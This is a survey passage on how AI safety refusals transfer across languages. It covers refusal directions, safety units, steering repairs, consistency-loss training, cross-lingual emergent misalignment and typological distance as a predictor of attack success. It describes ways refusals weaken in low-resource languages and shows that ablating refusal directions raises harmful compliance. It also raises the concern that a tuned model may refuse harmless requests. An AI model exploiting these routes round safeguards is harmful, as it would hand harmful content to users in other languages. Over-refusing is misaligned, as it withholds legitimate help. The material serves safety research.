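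Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for sharing in much smaller parts of a model: individual "safety units" that respond to harmful requests but not ordinary ones. Fewer than 0.3% of units were safety units shared with English. Models gave fewer harmful answers in languages that shared more of these units with English. Disrupting the shared units raised the attack success rate (ASR) outside English by 6 to 12 percentage points, while disrupting random units raised it by less than 1.5. Disrupting all of each language's safety units raised the average ASR by 26 to 37 points, so the units a language doesn't share with English seem to matter too.

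### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* extended PolyRefuse to three languages with less available text and tested Qwen2.5 14B. Belarusian is a Slavic language close to Russian, Bashkir is Turkic, and Tajik is a variety of Persian written in Cyrillic. The table uses the resource classes of Joshi and colleagues, where 5 is the highest.

| Language | Class | Compliance with harmful requests | After strengthening the English direction | Silhouette score |
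|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Compliance here means any reply that a classifier didn't count as a refusal, including a garbled or irrelevant one. In Belarusian, 24.7% of the replies were compliant in this sense, while about 16% were harmful. The difference may be larger in Bashkir and Tajik.

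The English direction worked in all three languages, and strengthening it more than halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik. So the model can refuse a Tajik request, but the request alone seldom triggers a refusal. This fits a failure to activate the refusal mechanism better than a complete lack of one, although compliance above 40% is still a poor result.

Transfer the other way was much weaker, though a Belarusian refusal direction worked almost as well as an English one in most languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had little or no effect even in their own languages. The study concludes that universality comes in degrees and depends on how safe the model already is in the source language. Its further conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably influence refusal in any language is too strong, because weakening refusal with the Tajik direction raised compliance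 in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%.

The method may also exaggerate the asymmetry. Wang and colleagues' procedure, which the study replicates, discards harmful requests that the model isn't inclined to refuse. In Bashkir few requests would pass that filter, and a direction computed from a handful of examples is noisy. Using a fixed layer can also hide a signal that the languages share at another layer. The study extracted English and Belarusian directions from layer 30, but the Bashkir signal was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal around layers 20 to 25.

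The study tested only one model, and the translation checkers knew Russian, Turkish and Persian but weren't native speakers of any of the three. They were least confident about Bashkir. The ranking matches the amount of text in each language, but five languages are too few to rule out the rival explanations.

### Lower scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues directly tested the distinction between recognising and acting. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and sorted them by share of Common Crawl into ten high-resource languages (above 1%), seven medium-resource ones (0.1 to 1%) and six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Their models were Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

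On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Gemma's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, and Qwen's from 85.6% to 28.8%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed low, at 9.8% in the low-resource languages. A human audit of 600 replies agreed with the automatic judge on 92.5% of them, but the judge tended to label other replies as refusals, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower.

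To test whether the models still recognised the harm, Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. They measured separation by the AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 in all of them, including those where models refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, as in the two-dimensional example, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses.

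This result is compatible with the low silhouette scores. The silhouette score uses distances in every dimension, so it falls when requests vary a lot in subject or wording. The AUC uses only the direction that matters for refusal, so it can be high even when the clusters overlap heavily overall.

It is less certain that a high AUC means the model recognises harm. The harmful requests come from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so the two sets differ in subject as well as intent. A score that tracked only words about weapons or fraud would also separate them. A stricter test would compare a request for a forged medical certificate with a request about replacing a lost one. Still, a classifier built from the high-resource directions in Gemma also did well on MultiJail, where its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful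 and harmless requests) reached 0.93, so it can't depend entirely on quirks of one dataset.

### Moving the threshold

If the scores are intact but too low, a better threshold should restore many refusals without new training. Aziz and colleagues built a repair on that idea:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each high-resource language and summarise them in ten dimensions, so that the classifier isn't limited to a single direction.
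2. Train a simple classifier on the position of each request in those dimensions.
3. Use a few harmful and harmless examples in the target language to choose the score above which a request counts as harmful.
4. While the model is answering, strengthen the harmfulness direction if the classifier flags the request, and weaken it if not.

The model's parameters never change. The table shows refusal selectivity (harmful minus harmless refusals), averaged over the six low-resource languages.

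| Model | No repair | High-resource examples only | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the target-language examples, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 54.5 points. The harmless requests matter because a method can refuse most harmful requests by refusing most requests of any kind. With the same examples, an older method, AdaSteer, made Llama refuse 83 to 93% of harmful requests, depending on the language, but also 79 to 92% of harmless ones.

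The repair is a good test of the diagnosis because it can only use distinctions the model already makes. Sixty-four examples are far too few to teach a model what harm looks like in Khmer. In Llama, a threshold from high-resource languages made selectivity worse, while one from the target language more than doubled it, as expected if the target-language scores are informative but at a different level from those in high-resource languages.

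But the repaired models still answered about a third of the harmful requests, for reasons that differed by model. In Gemma, 93.7% of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier misclassified as harmless. In Qwen, 67.8% were requests that the classifier flagged correctly but the model answered even with the direction strengthened. These were about a quarter of all harmful requests in Qwen's low-resource languages. In Llama, the two causes were about equally common. The paper's title is therefore too simple in attributing the failures to action and not representation. The paper's conclusion, that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures, is more careful.

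Refusal rates in Amharic depend heavily on the model. Before the repair, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful Amharic requests and Llama refused 9.8%. With target-language examples, both still refused only about 32%. Gemma refused 72.7% without any repair, so Amharic itself does not make refusal impossible.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

A study of four African languages seems to show the opposite. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, conclude that models keep less than a tenth of the English refusal signal in most cases. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions from the Do-Not-Answer dataset, then wrote a second version of each that fitted local culture. The team measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests appears in the other language:

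$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_L}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%,$$

where $r_{\text{en}}$ and $r_L$ are the differences between the two averages, before anyone divides by the length. In the two-dimensional example, $r_{\text{en}} = (3, 4)$ and $r_L = (3, 3) - (1, 0) = (2, 3)$, so the language retains $18/25 = 72\%$. A negative value means that harmful requests score lower than harmless ones along the English direction.

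These are the results for the literal translations.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

The culturally adapted versions lowered ten of the twelve figures, but none by more than 3.2 points. By this measure, the language of a request matters much more than how well it fits the culture.

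A small positive value is compatible with Aziz and colleagues' results, because the retained share compares a language's gap between harmful and harmless scores with the English gap, while the AUC depends on how large the gap is relative to the variation in scores within that language. For example, if the gap is 5 in English and 0.4 in Twi, Twi retains 8%. If the harmful and harmless scores in Twi each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, a harmful request still scores higher than a harmless one about 92% of the time.

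The negative values conflict with the AUCs that Aziz and colleagues found, which are well above 0.5 for Amharic and Swahili in both Llama and Qwen. If harmful Amharic requests score lower than harmless ones on average, the AUC should normally be below 0.5. The choice of layer could explain the difference in Llama, where Oppong and colleagues report layer 16 and Aziz and colleagues used layer 10, but it is a poor explanation for Qwen, where the layers were 16 and 15. The studies also used different requests, and one took its direction from English alone while the other pooled ten languages.

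The 23-language study gives stronger evidence on whether usable information about harm exists at all. It chose each layer by its effect on refusal and then showed that changing the signal changes the answers. Oppong and colleagues didn't intervene, and they describe their evidence as correlational. They also warn that the tokenizer breaks Amharic into so many pieces that the measurements may be distorted.

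In Llama, the geometry in one study matches the pattern of refusals in the other. Oppong and colleagues found that Swahili retained far more of the English signal than Amharic, and Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili and 9.8% in Amharic. Both teams suspect that models can understand a harmful request without refusing it. Oppong and colleagues cite Mistral answering a harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili, though native speakers in their study generally rated its Swahili as weak.

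Their measure of behaviour is less convincing because it probably misses most refusals. They calculated the probability that a model would produce one of a list of standard refusal phrases, and it averaged about 1% across all four languages. In Swahili it was 0.2%, yet Aziz and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models refused 38.6% and 22.9% of harmful Swahili requests.

### Training the languages to match

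*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's representations, whereas recalibration works with the existing ones. The method trains the model with DPO on English answers and adds a second loss that pulls together the representations of the same request in ten languages. This requires translations of the requests but not of the answers.

For each request, the model produces one vector per language, which training scales to length 1. Bu and colleagues put the vectors side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values $d_1 \ge d_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of several perpendicular directions. If all the vectors lie on one line, only $d_1$ is above zero. The multilingual consistency loss is

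$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{e^{d_1/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{d_j/\tau}},$$

averaged over the requests, where $\tau$ controls how strict the loss is. With two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity $c$ (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular), the singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$ when $c$ is not negative. For $\tau = 0.2$, the loss is 0.69 at $c = 0$, about 0.07 at $c = 0.5$ and almost zero at $c = 1$.

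Bu and colleagues also tested English-only DPO directly. The table shows the share of Qwen2.5 7B's answers to 180 test requests that a judge model rated safe.

| Language | Before | English DPO | English DPO with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Arabic | 93.9% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 95.0% |
| Urdu | 33.9% | 50.6% | 92.8% |
| Pashto | 21.1% | 30.0% | 91.1% |
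| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 97.2% |
| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% |
| Average of all ten | 59.6% | 66.4% | 95.9% |

English DPO removed 92% of the unsafe answers in English, 37% in Bengali and 1% in Swahili. These relative reductions are far smaller than those in the RefusEU experiment, whose languages were all European. English DPO also barely changed the similarity between the languages' representations. Training on English preference pairs therefore appears to rely on what a model already shares between languages, without making it share more.

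The Swahili figures probably overstate both the danger and the improvement. On MultiJail, the same untuned model gave harmful answers to only 30.8% of the Swahili requests. The MultiJail judge can mark a reply as invalid if it is irrelevant or not a natural sentence, but the judge used for the table scores only safety and helpfulness, so it may count nonsense as unsafe. The MultiJail results still show a real difference, with a Swahili ASR of 25.1% after English DPO and 0.6% with the consistency loss. In five languages outside the consistency training, including Thai and Javanese, average ASR was 8.1% before tuning, 3.6% after English DPO and 0.5% with the consistency loss.

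Bu and colleagues didn't test whether the tuned model refuses harmless requests, and there are reasons to worry that it does. Every training pair marks a safe answer as better than an unsafe one, and the consistency loss pulls translations together without keeping different requests apart. A model could satisfy both losses by treating most Swahili requests as harmful. When the researchers deliberately corrupted 30% of the translations, the average share of safe answers did not fall (96.6%). They interpret this as a sign of robustness, but a model that refuses whatever it can't understand would be expected to produce the same result. They also report that the tuned model often answers in English when prompted in low-resource languages and blocks harmful requests when its comprehension is uncertain.

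A multilingual multiple-choice test gives some evidence that the models don't refuse everything. With the consistency loss, Qwen's score was 2 points lower than after English DPO alone, and Gemma's was 5 points higher. But this kind of test can't show whether a model still helps with harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

Pulling Swahili representations toward English ones is a less informative test of the diagnosis than recalibration, because it would produce more refusals whether it supplied missing information about harm or amplified information that was already there.

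### Harmful training spreads too

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples behaves badly in general. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* examines whether this spreads from one language to others. The researchers fine-tuned 3.35-billion-parameter models from the Tiny Aya family on harmful English text and tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

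The misalignment appeared in all eight languages and was strongest in those whose internal representations overlapped most with a misalignment direction that the languages seem to share. English training therefore affected Turkish, Hausa and Yoruba too, even though they differ greatly from English and from one another.

What a model shares between languages plausibly carries over both refusal training and harmful training, since a gradient step passes through the same parameters whether the examples are good or bad. If overlap with English determines how far both transfer, a language that gains little from English refusal training should also lose little from harmful English data. Measuring both effects in the same model would test this. It would also show whether harmful behaviour, which doesn't require a model to recognise anything, spreads further than refusal.

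## Typological distance as a predictor

If English refusal training reaches other languages through representations they share with English, then languages more similar in structure to English should gain more from it. Many safety papers assume this. To test it, researchers need a measure of how much two languages differ in structure, and most take it from the URIEL database or its successor, URIEL+.

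### Turning grammar into a number

*URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) merges several databases to describe each language with yes/no features, such as whether the verb comes before the object. Yes is 1 and no is 0, so each language becomes a vector. There are 474 features for syntax, 133 for morphology and 193 for sounds. The original URIEL had no separate group for morphology.

The typological distance between two languages with vectors $u$ and $v$ is the angle between the vectors, as a share of a right angle:

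$$d(u,v) = \frac{2}{\pi}\,\arccos\!\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

Distances range from 0, for two languages with the same features, to 1, for two with none in common. URIEL's documentation was ambiguous about the formula, so Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024) tried several candidates in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, and this one reproduced at least 93% of the published distances.

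Here are two invented languages with four features.

| Feature | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Verb before object | 1 | 1 |
| Prepositions | 1 | 0 |
| Plural endings | 1 | 1 |
| Case endings | 0 | 1 |

Each vector has three ones, so its length is $\sqrt{3}$. The vectors share two ones, so $u \cdot v = 2$ and the fraction is $2/3$. The angle with that cosine is about 48.2 degrees, and the distance is $48.2/90 \approx 0.54$.

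Now suppose nobody has recorded whether B has plural endings. The original URIEL fills such gaps with 0, which raises the distance to 0.73. B seems less similar only because linguists know less about it. Toossi and colleagues found that 31% of URIEL's languages have no recorded typological features. URIEL gives each of these languages a vector of ones, so any two of them come out identical.

URIEL+ gives no distance for two languages without shared data unless the user fills the gaps by imputation, which estimates the missing values from the known ones. Overall, 87% of the values are missing. Khan and colleagues hid a fifth of the known values and tried to recover them. The best method, SoftImpute, got 88.8% right, but using each feature's average got 80.2%.

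The distance also depends on how the features are worded. If neither A nor B has tones, a feature called "has tones" adds a 0 to both vectors and leaves the distance at 0.54. A feature called "lacks tones" would add a 1 to both and lower the distance to 0.46, although the languages are the same. Features can also overlap. *Modality Matching Matters* (Ng, Khan and colleagues, 2025) points out that URIEL+ has separate features for subject-object-verb and subject-verb-object order, so one difference in word order counts twice.

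Researchers can also compute distances from one kind of information at a time:

- Syntactic distance uses only the features of sentence structure.
- Inventory distance compares which consonants and vowels the languages have.
- Genetic distance compares the families and branches they belong to. Sharing a small branch such as Germanic counts no more than sharing a whole family such as Indo-European.
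- Geographic distance uses one point on the map per language. English sits near London and Spanish near Madrid, far from most of their speakers.

Distances based on sound seem the least relevant to written requests. *Cross-Lingual Syntactic Transfer through Unsupervised Adaptation of Invertible Projections* (2019), an early study of transfer from English to distant languages, left them out because they mostly describe features within words, and averaged the genetic, geographic and syntactic distances instead. None of these distances includes script, so studies have to record it separately, as *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) does for 38 languages.

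### Where the numbers look wrong

The original URIEL put Croatian and Serbian, whose speakers understand each other almost perfectly, at a typological distance of 0.90. URIEL+ corrects this to 0, but some of its other distances are still hard to believe. These are some of the URIEL+ distances that Da Silva and Westphall used in *Além da Distância Linguística* ("Beyond Linguistic Distance"), presented at a Brazilian cybersecurity symposium in 2026.

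| From | Danish | Norwegian | Finnish | Italian | Russian | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Portuguese | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Swedish | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Finnish is typologically slightly closer to English than Italian is, despite its many grammatical cases. Norwegian is farther from Portuguese than Swahili is, though Norwegian and Portuguese are both Indo-European. Norwegian is much farther from Swedish than Danish is, although speakers of all three can largely understand one another. These Norwegian distances are most likely due to gaps or errors in the Norwegian records.

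Small errors like these can reorder the languages, because seven of the study's 12 other languages are at distances of 0.44 to 0.48 from English. Khan and colleagues also compared URIEL+ with a measure that linguists had designed for 20 pairs of Central and South American languages. The rank correlation was only 0.19, up from −0.05 for the original URIEL.

### The argument from distance

The case for distance as a predictor of safety has two premises and a conclusion:

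1. Tuning on English pairs changes answers in another language only through what that language shares with English inside the model.
2. The more a language differs from English in structure, the less it shares.
3. So the farther a language is from English, the less of the tuning carries over.

*LSR* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark for West African languages, treats typological distance as the common explanation of earlier findings. But one of those findings compares high-resource with low-resource languages, and another concerns languages that are both low-resource and distant from English, so neither can show that distance is responsible.

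*Lost in Translation?* (2026) compares its own results in Indian languages with another team's results in European ones to test the effect of typological distance. Refusal rates were above 80% in the European languages and less than half as high in the Indian ones. However, the models in *Lost in Translation?* refused only 39.3% of harmful requests even in English, so much of the difference may come from the models.

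The first premise follows from how training works, but the second needs evidence. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They used small models with the same architecture, each trained on a comparable amount of text in a single language. They gave translations of the same sentences to two models at a time and measured how similarly the models arranged them internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average over 36 language pairs was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that they no longer matched.

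Closely related languages scored higher. English and German reached 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic reached 0.64. The table shows how each URIEL distance correlated with similarity.

| Distance | Correlation with similarity |
|---|---|
| Syntactic | −0.60 |
| Genetic | −0.45 |
| Geographic | −0.39 |
| Sound inventory | −0.21 (not significant) |

This is good support for the second premise, because the amount of text can't explain the pattern. But a correlation of −0.60 accounts for only about 36% of the variation. The 36 pairs also aren't independent, since they come from only nine languages, and the four distances correlate with one another.

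Scores also decline only slightly with distance. English scored 0.86 with French and 0.82 with Chinese in the last layer, and 0.82 with Swahili in the middle layer. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues then rotated the English model's representations to fit another model's and checked how often a rotated English sentence was closest to its translation. At the best layer, this was true for 98% of French sentences and 92% of Arabic ones.

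Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if refusal depends on the part of the representations that distant languages don't share. It may not, because two languages can differ a great deal overall and still share the small part of the representations that refusal depends on. The harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues computed worked even in languages where models often failed to refuse.

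### Distance and ability

Much more evidence exists on whether distance predicts how well models do tasks such as solving problems or translating. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on 30,000 school mathematics problems in 15 languages. The problems are the same in every language apart from local details such as names and currencies, so differences in difficulty between tests can't distort the comparison.

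When several factors were estimated together, each additional standard deviation of distance from English multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.78, while each additional standard deviation of web text (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied them by about 2.2. Distance therefore matters, but much less than the amount of text. Larger models narrowed the gap due to scarce text but had no detectable effect on the gap due to distance.

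The distance effect may partly reflect tokenization rather than grammar. Across these 15 languages, distance correlated at 0.8 with tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Enevoldsen and colleagues adjusted for each model's deviation from a language's average fertility but not for the average itself, so their estimate of the distance effect includes any harm from splitting words into many tokens.

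Properties of the languages explained 92% of the variation in average scores between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models scored in individual languages. A developer who wants to know whether one model will refuse in Turkish needs to predict the second kind.

These scores measure how well a model performs in a language, not how much it gained from training in another. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) took published estimates of how much pretraining on one language helps another, for 24 languages, and tried to predict them from 387 grammatical features. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

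| Information used | Correlation with measured transfer |
|---|---|
| One number for typological similarity | 0.04 |
| Script, family, region and amount of text | 0.62 |
| All 387 grammatical features | 0.71 |

The forest made these predictions for a language whose transfer scores were not in its training data. The single similarity number was nearly useless, although it came from the same kind of information. The features did better than script, family, region and text, but not by enough to rule out chance. When Harmsen and colleagues chose the forest's settings without using the held-out language, its correlation fell to 0.58. When neither language in a pair appeared in the training data, the correlation was 0.41. So much of the forest's accuracy came from training on other pairs that included one of the two languages.

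Distance is also an unreliable guide to the best training language. *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ng, Rifandi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the best achievable score a developer would lose by training on the typologically closest language. On one topic classification test with the model XLM-R, the loss was 27.6%, compared with 13.0% for always choosing English. On another, the losses were 46.0% and 44.9%. Averaging six distances cut the loss on the second test to 29.9% but didn't help on the first. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) found across 263 languages that the effect of similarity depends on the task, the form of the input and the definition of similarity.

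Translation offers a way to tell whether a language is hard for a model because it differs from English or because it would be hard whatever the source language. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested translation from seven languages, including Turkish and Vietnamese, into 52 others. They used NLLB-200, a dedicated translation system, and Tower+, a large language model tuned for translation, and controlled for the amount of web text and for shared script.

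Genetic distance between the source and target languages predicted worse translations by NLLB-200 but had no detectable effect on those by Tower+ (p = 0.95). Head-final order, in which the main word of a phrase comes last, as in Turkish and Japanese, predicted worse translations by both models.

Hirak and colleagues found no significant interaction between source and target head direction in NLLB-200's translations. If distance were the problem, translating into a head-final language should be easier from Turkish, which is also head-final, than from English. The test is weak because it covers only seven source languages, but it suggests that head-final languages are harder for these models to produce whatever the source language. A study that uses only English as the source would mistake that difficulty for an effect of distance.

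### Eight assistants in 13 languages

Da Silva and Westphall directly tested whether distance predicts safety. They chose eight assistants, two each specialised for Portuguese, Italian, Swedish and Bulgarian. Before the analysis, they labelled one assistant in each pair weak and the other strong, based on how recent it was and how well its developers had documented its safety training. They predicted that harmful answers would become more common as the language of the request grew more distant from the one the assistant was specialised for.

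The study machine-translated a standard set of harmful requests into 13 languages and translated the answers back into English. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much useful harmful content it contained. Any score above 0 counted as harmful, so the attack success rate includes answers that were only slightly useful. The full dataset has 36,189 rows, including 4,021 from a ninth model, Llama 3.1 8B, used as an English reference. The main analysis used 31,778 rows from the other eight models.

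The analysis was a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the effect of distance while allowing for differences between assistants, requests and languages. For assistant $M$, request $k$ and language $L$, it has the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{1-P(\text{harmful})} = \alpha + \delta_M + \beta_1\, z(\text{distance}) + \beta_2\, z(\text{competence}) + a_k + b_L.$$

- $\alpha$ is the overall baseline, and $\delta_M$ adjusts it for how unsafe the assistant is in general.
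- $\beta_1$ is the effect of one standard deviation of distance from the assistant's own language. The prediction was that it would be positive.
- $\beta_2$ is the effect of competence. Da Silva and Westphall call this specialisation and measure it with a reading test, combining accuracy with how often the assistant gives the same answer as in its own language.
- $a_k$ and $b_L$ absorb what is peculiar to each request and each language.

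The estimate of $\beta_1$ was −0.117, so each standard deviation of distance multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{-0.117} \approx 0.89$, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 0.93. An ASR of 50% would fall to about 47%. The effect is small and in the opposite direction to the prediction. It stayed negative when da Silva and Westphall used a different statistical method and when they controlled for how much longer each request became in tokens.

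Competence had a much larger effect. Each standard deviation increase in competence roughly tripled the odds of a harmful answer, although da Silva and Westphall had expected competence to make the assistants safer.

### Why weak models look safe in Swahili

The results for each assistant help explain both surprises. The last column is the rank correlation between ASR and distance from the assistant's own language.

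| Assistant | Own language | ASR in own language | ASR in English | ASR in Swahili | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagui-7B | Portuguese | 92% | 98% | 9% | −0.53 |
| BgGPT-7B | Bulgarian | 90% | 94% | 13% | −0.36 |
| AI Sweden Llama-3 | Swedish | 73% | 72% | 9% | −0.56 |
| LLaMAntino-2 | Italian | 67% | 65% | 3% | −0.72 |
| GPT-SW3 | Swedish | 59% | 73% | 3% | −0.68 |
| BgGPT-Gemma-2 | Bulgarian | 9% | 11% | 18% | +0.42 |
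| LLaMAntino-3-ANITA | Italian | 8% | 1% | 41% | +0.16 |
| Sabiá-3 | Portuguese | 5% | 1% | 36% | +0.52 |

The five assistants that are least safe in their own languages look the safest in Swahili, probably because they can't write a useful answer in Swahili, harmful or otherwise, and the judge gives useless answers a score of 0.

To give a harmful answer, a model has to comply with the request and be able to answer it usefully. Suppose an unsafe assistant complies with 90% of harmful requests in every language, but can answer usefully 95% of the time in its own language and 10% of the time in Swahili. Its attack success rate (ASR) falls from about 86% to 9%, even though it refuses no more often. Suppose a safer and more capable assistant complies with 5% of harmful requests in its own language and 50% in Swahili, and can answer usefully 95% and 80% of the time. Its ASR rises from about 5%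 to 40%. A loss of refusals can show up in the ASR only for the safer assistant, because the unsafe one rarely refuses in any language.

The reading test results fit this account. In the five unsafe assistants, ASR was higher in languages they read better, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.86. In the three safer ones, the correlations were negative, from −0.07 to −0.67. The regression estimates one effect of competence for all eight assistants, so it can't properly correct for competence when its effect runs in opposite directions in the two groups.

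*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that handle text and images. Several low-resource languages had low attack rates without any rise in refusals, which the paper calls "robustness-by-failure".

The safer assistants are therefore the better test of the distance argument, and the correlations for all three have the predicted sign. But with 13 languages, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of the three does. Sabiá-3's rates in languages other than Swahili range only from 1% to 11%, so its correlation depends mostly on how small differences are ranked.

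Da Silva and Westphall also ran the regression on the four strong assistants alone, and distance again had a negative effect, with an odds ratio of 0.76. The result isn't good evidence about safe models, because one of the four, AI Sweden Llama-3, gave more than half of the group's harmful answers.

The paper had also required the slope to have the same sign for both assistants in each pair. Only the Swedish pair met this condition, and both of its slopes were negative. The paper's conclusion says this pair kept the expected sign, but the expected sign was positive.

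### What the test can't settle

The study measures distance from each assistant's own language, which may be the wrong language to measure from. Several of the assistants build on models that learned to refuse mainly in English. Sabiá-3 and LLaMAntino-3-ANITA were both safer in English than in the languages they specialise in. For them, distance from English could be the better predictor.

A rough check with the English reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggests that distance from English only weakly predicts how often it gives harmful answers. Across all 13 languages, the rank correlation between distance and the published ASR is about 0.3, and without English it is about 0.1. The model gave harmful answers to 3% of requests in English and 39% in Swahili, the farthest language from English in the study, but the languages in between do not follow this pattern. Bulgarian and Ukrainian are both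 Slavic languages written in Cyrillic, and both are 0.46 from English, yet the ASR was 20% in Bulgarian and 5% in Ukrainian. Danish, the closest language to English, had an ASR of 13%, while Russian, at 0.50, had 8%.

The choice of languages limits all of these results. Ten of the 13 are Indo-European, and 11 are European. Swahili is the only one with little available text, so a high ASR there could reflect scarce text as easily as distance. The sample includes no Turkic language, no isolate and no language from East or South Asia. A relationship that holds between English and Khmer could go undetected among languages that are nearly all between 0.3 and 0.6 apart.

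Translation adds further noise. Da Silva and Westphall excluded 48 faulty translations, 20 of them Finnish and 10 Ukrainian, but relied on a language model to identify them. Translating the answers back into English could also remove useful details, especially from the Swahili answers, and make the answers look safer than they were.

The study also tested only finished assistants, so it can't show how much English-only preference tuning carries over. It does show that URIEL+ distance is a poor guide to which languages to check first for unsafe answers. A tester who ranked languages by distance for Sabiá-3 would have checked Norwegian, with an ASR of 8%, before Swahili, with 36%.

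### Particular features instead of one distance

A single distance measure might predict poorly even if grammar matters, because it gives equal weight to features that affect the model and features that don't. Rood (2025), in *Linguistic Typology as a Predictor of Multilingual Large Language Model Trustworthiness*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined features separately. Rood tested four models of similar size, Aya Expanse 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on several criteria of trustworthiness. Some features correlated moderately to very strongly with differences in trustworthiness between languages. The most consistent were features of nouns, verbs and word order, along with token overlap, which measures shared vocabulary pieces rather than grammar. Adding typology to a predictive model significantly reduced its error in five of eight tasks.

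The correlations appeared only in language pairs that included English, as one would expect if models learn to be trustworthy mainly in English and lose some of that trustworthiness in other languages. But which features mattered changed from one criterion to another, and testing many features against several criteria will produce some strong correlations by chance. The abstract doesn't mention a correction for this, and the university has embargoed the full thesis until May 2027. Until other researchers find that the same features matter in new languages, these features are better treated as hypotheses than as predictors.

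## Training data, script, tokenization and competence as rival predictors

URIEL+ distance was a poor predictor of which languages get unsafe answers. Four other candidate predictors are the amount of text a model has seen in a language, the language's script, the tokenizer's fertility and the model's competence in the language. Each correlates with safety in at least one study. They also correlate with one another, so if a study measures only one, its apparent effect can include the effects of the other three.

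### How each could cause leakage

If a model has seen little text in Lao, for example, its representations of Lao could barely overlap with its English ones, and English preference pairs would then change its Lao answers very little. A developer could test this directly by adding Lao text to the pretraining data and changing nothing else. Outside researchers can't do that, and they rarely know how much Lao a model has seen, so they use the language's share of Common Crawl as a proxy, which can be misleading. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) point out in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* that Qwen3 comes from a Chinese developer and has probably seen more Chinese than the web share suggests.

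Script could matter because languages that use the Latin alphabet share names, loanwords and word fragments with English, and a model can reuse what it has learned about those pieces. Serbian offers a good test, since its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters. An experimenter can write the same request in each script, which keeps grammar and vocabulary constant. (The model may still have seen more text in one script than in the other.)

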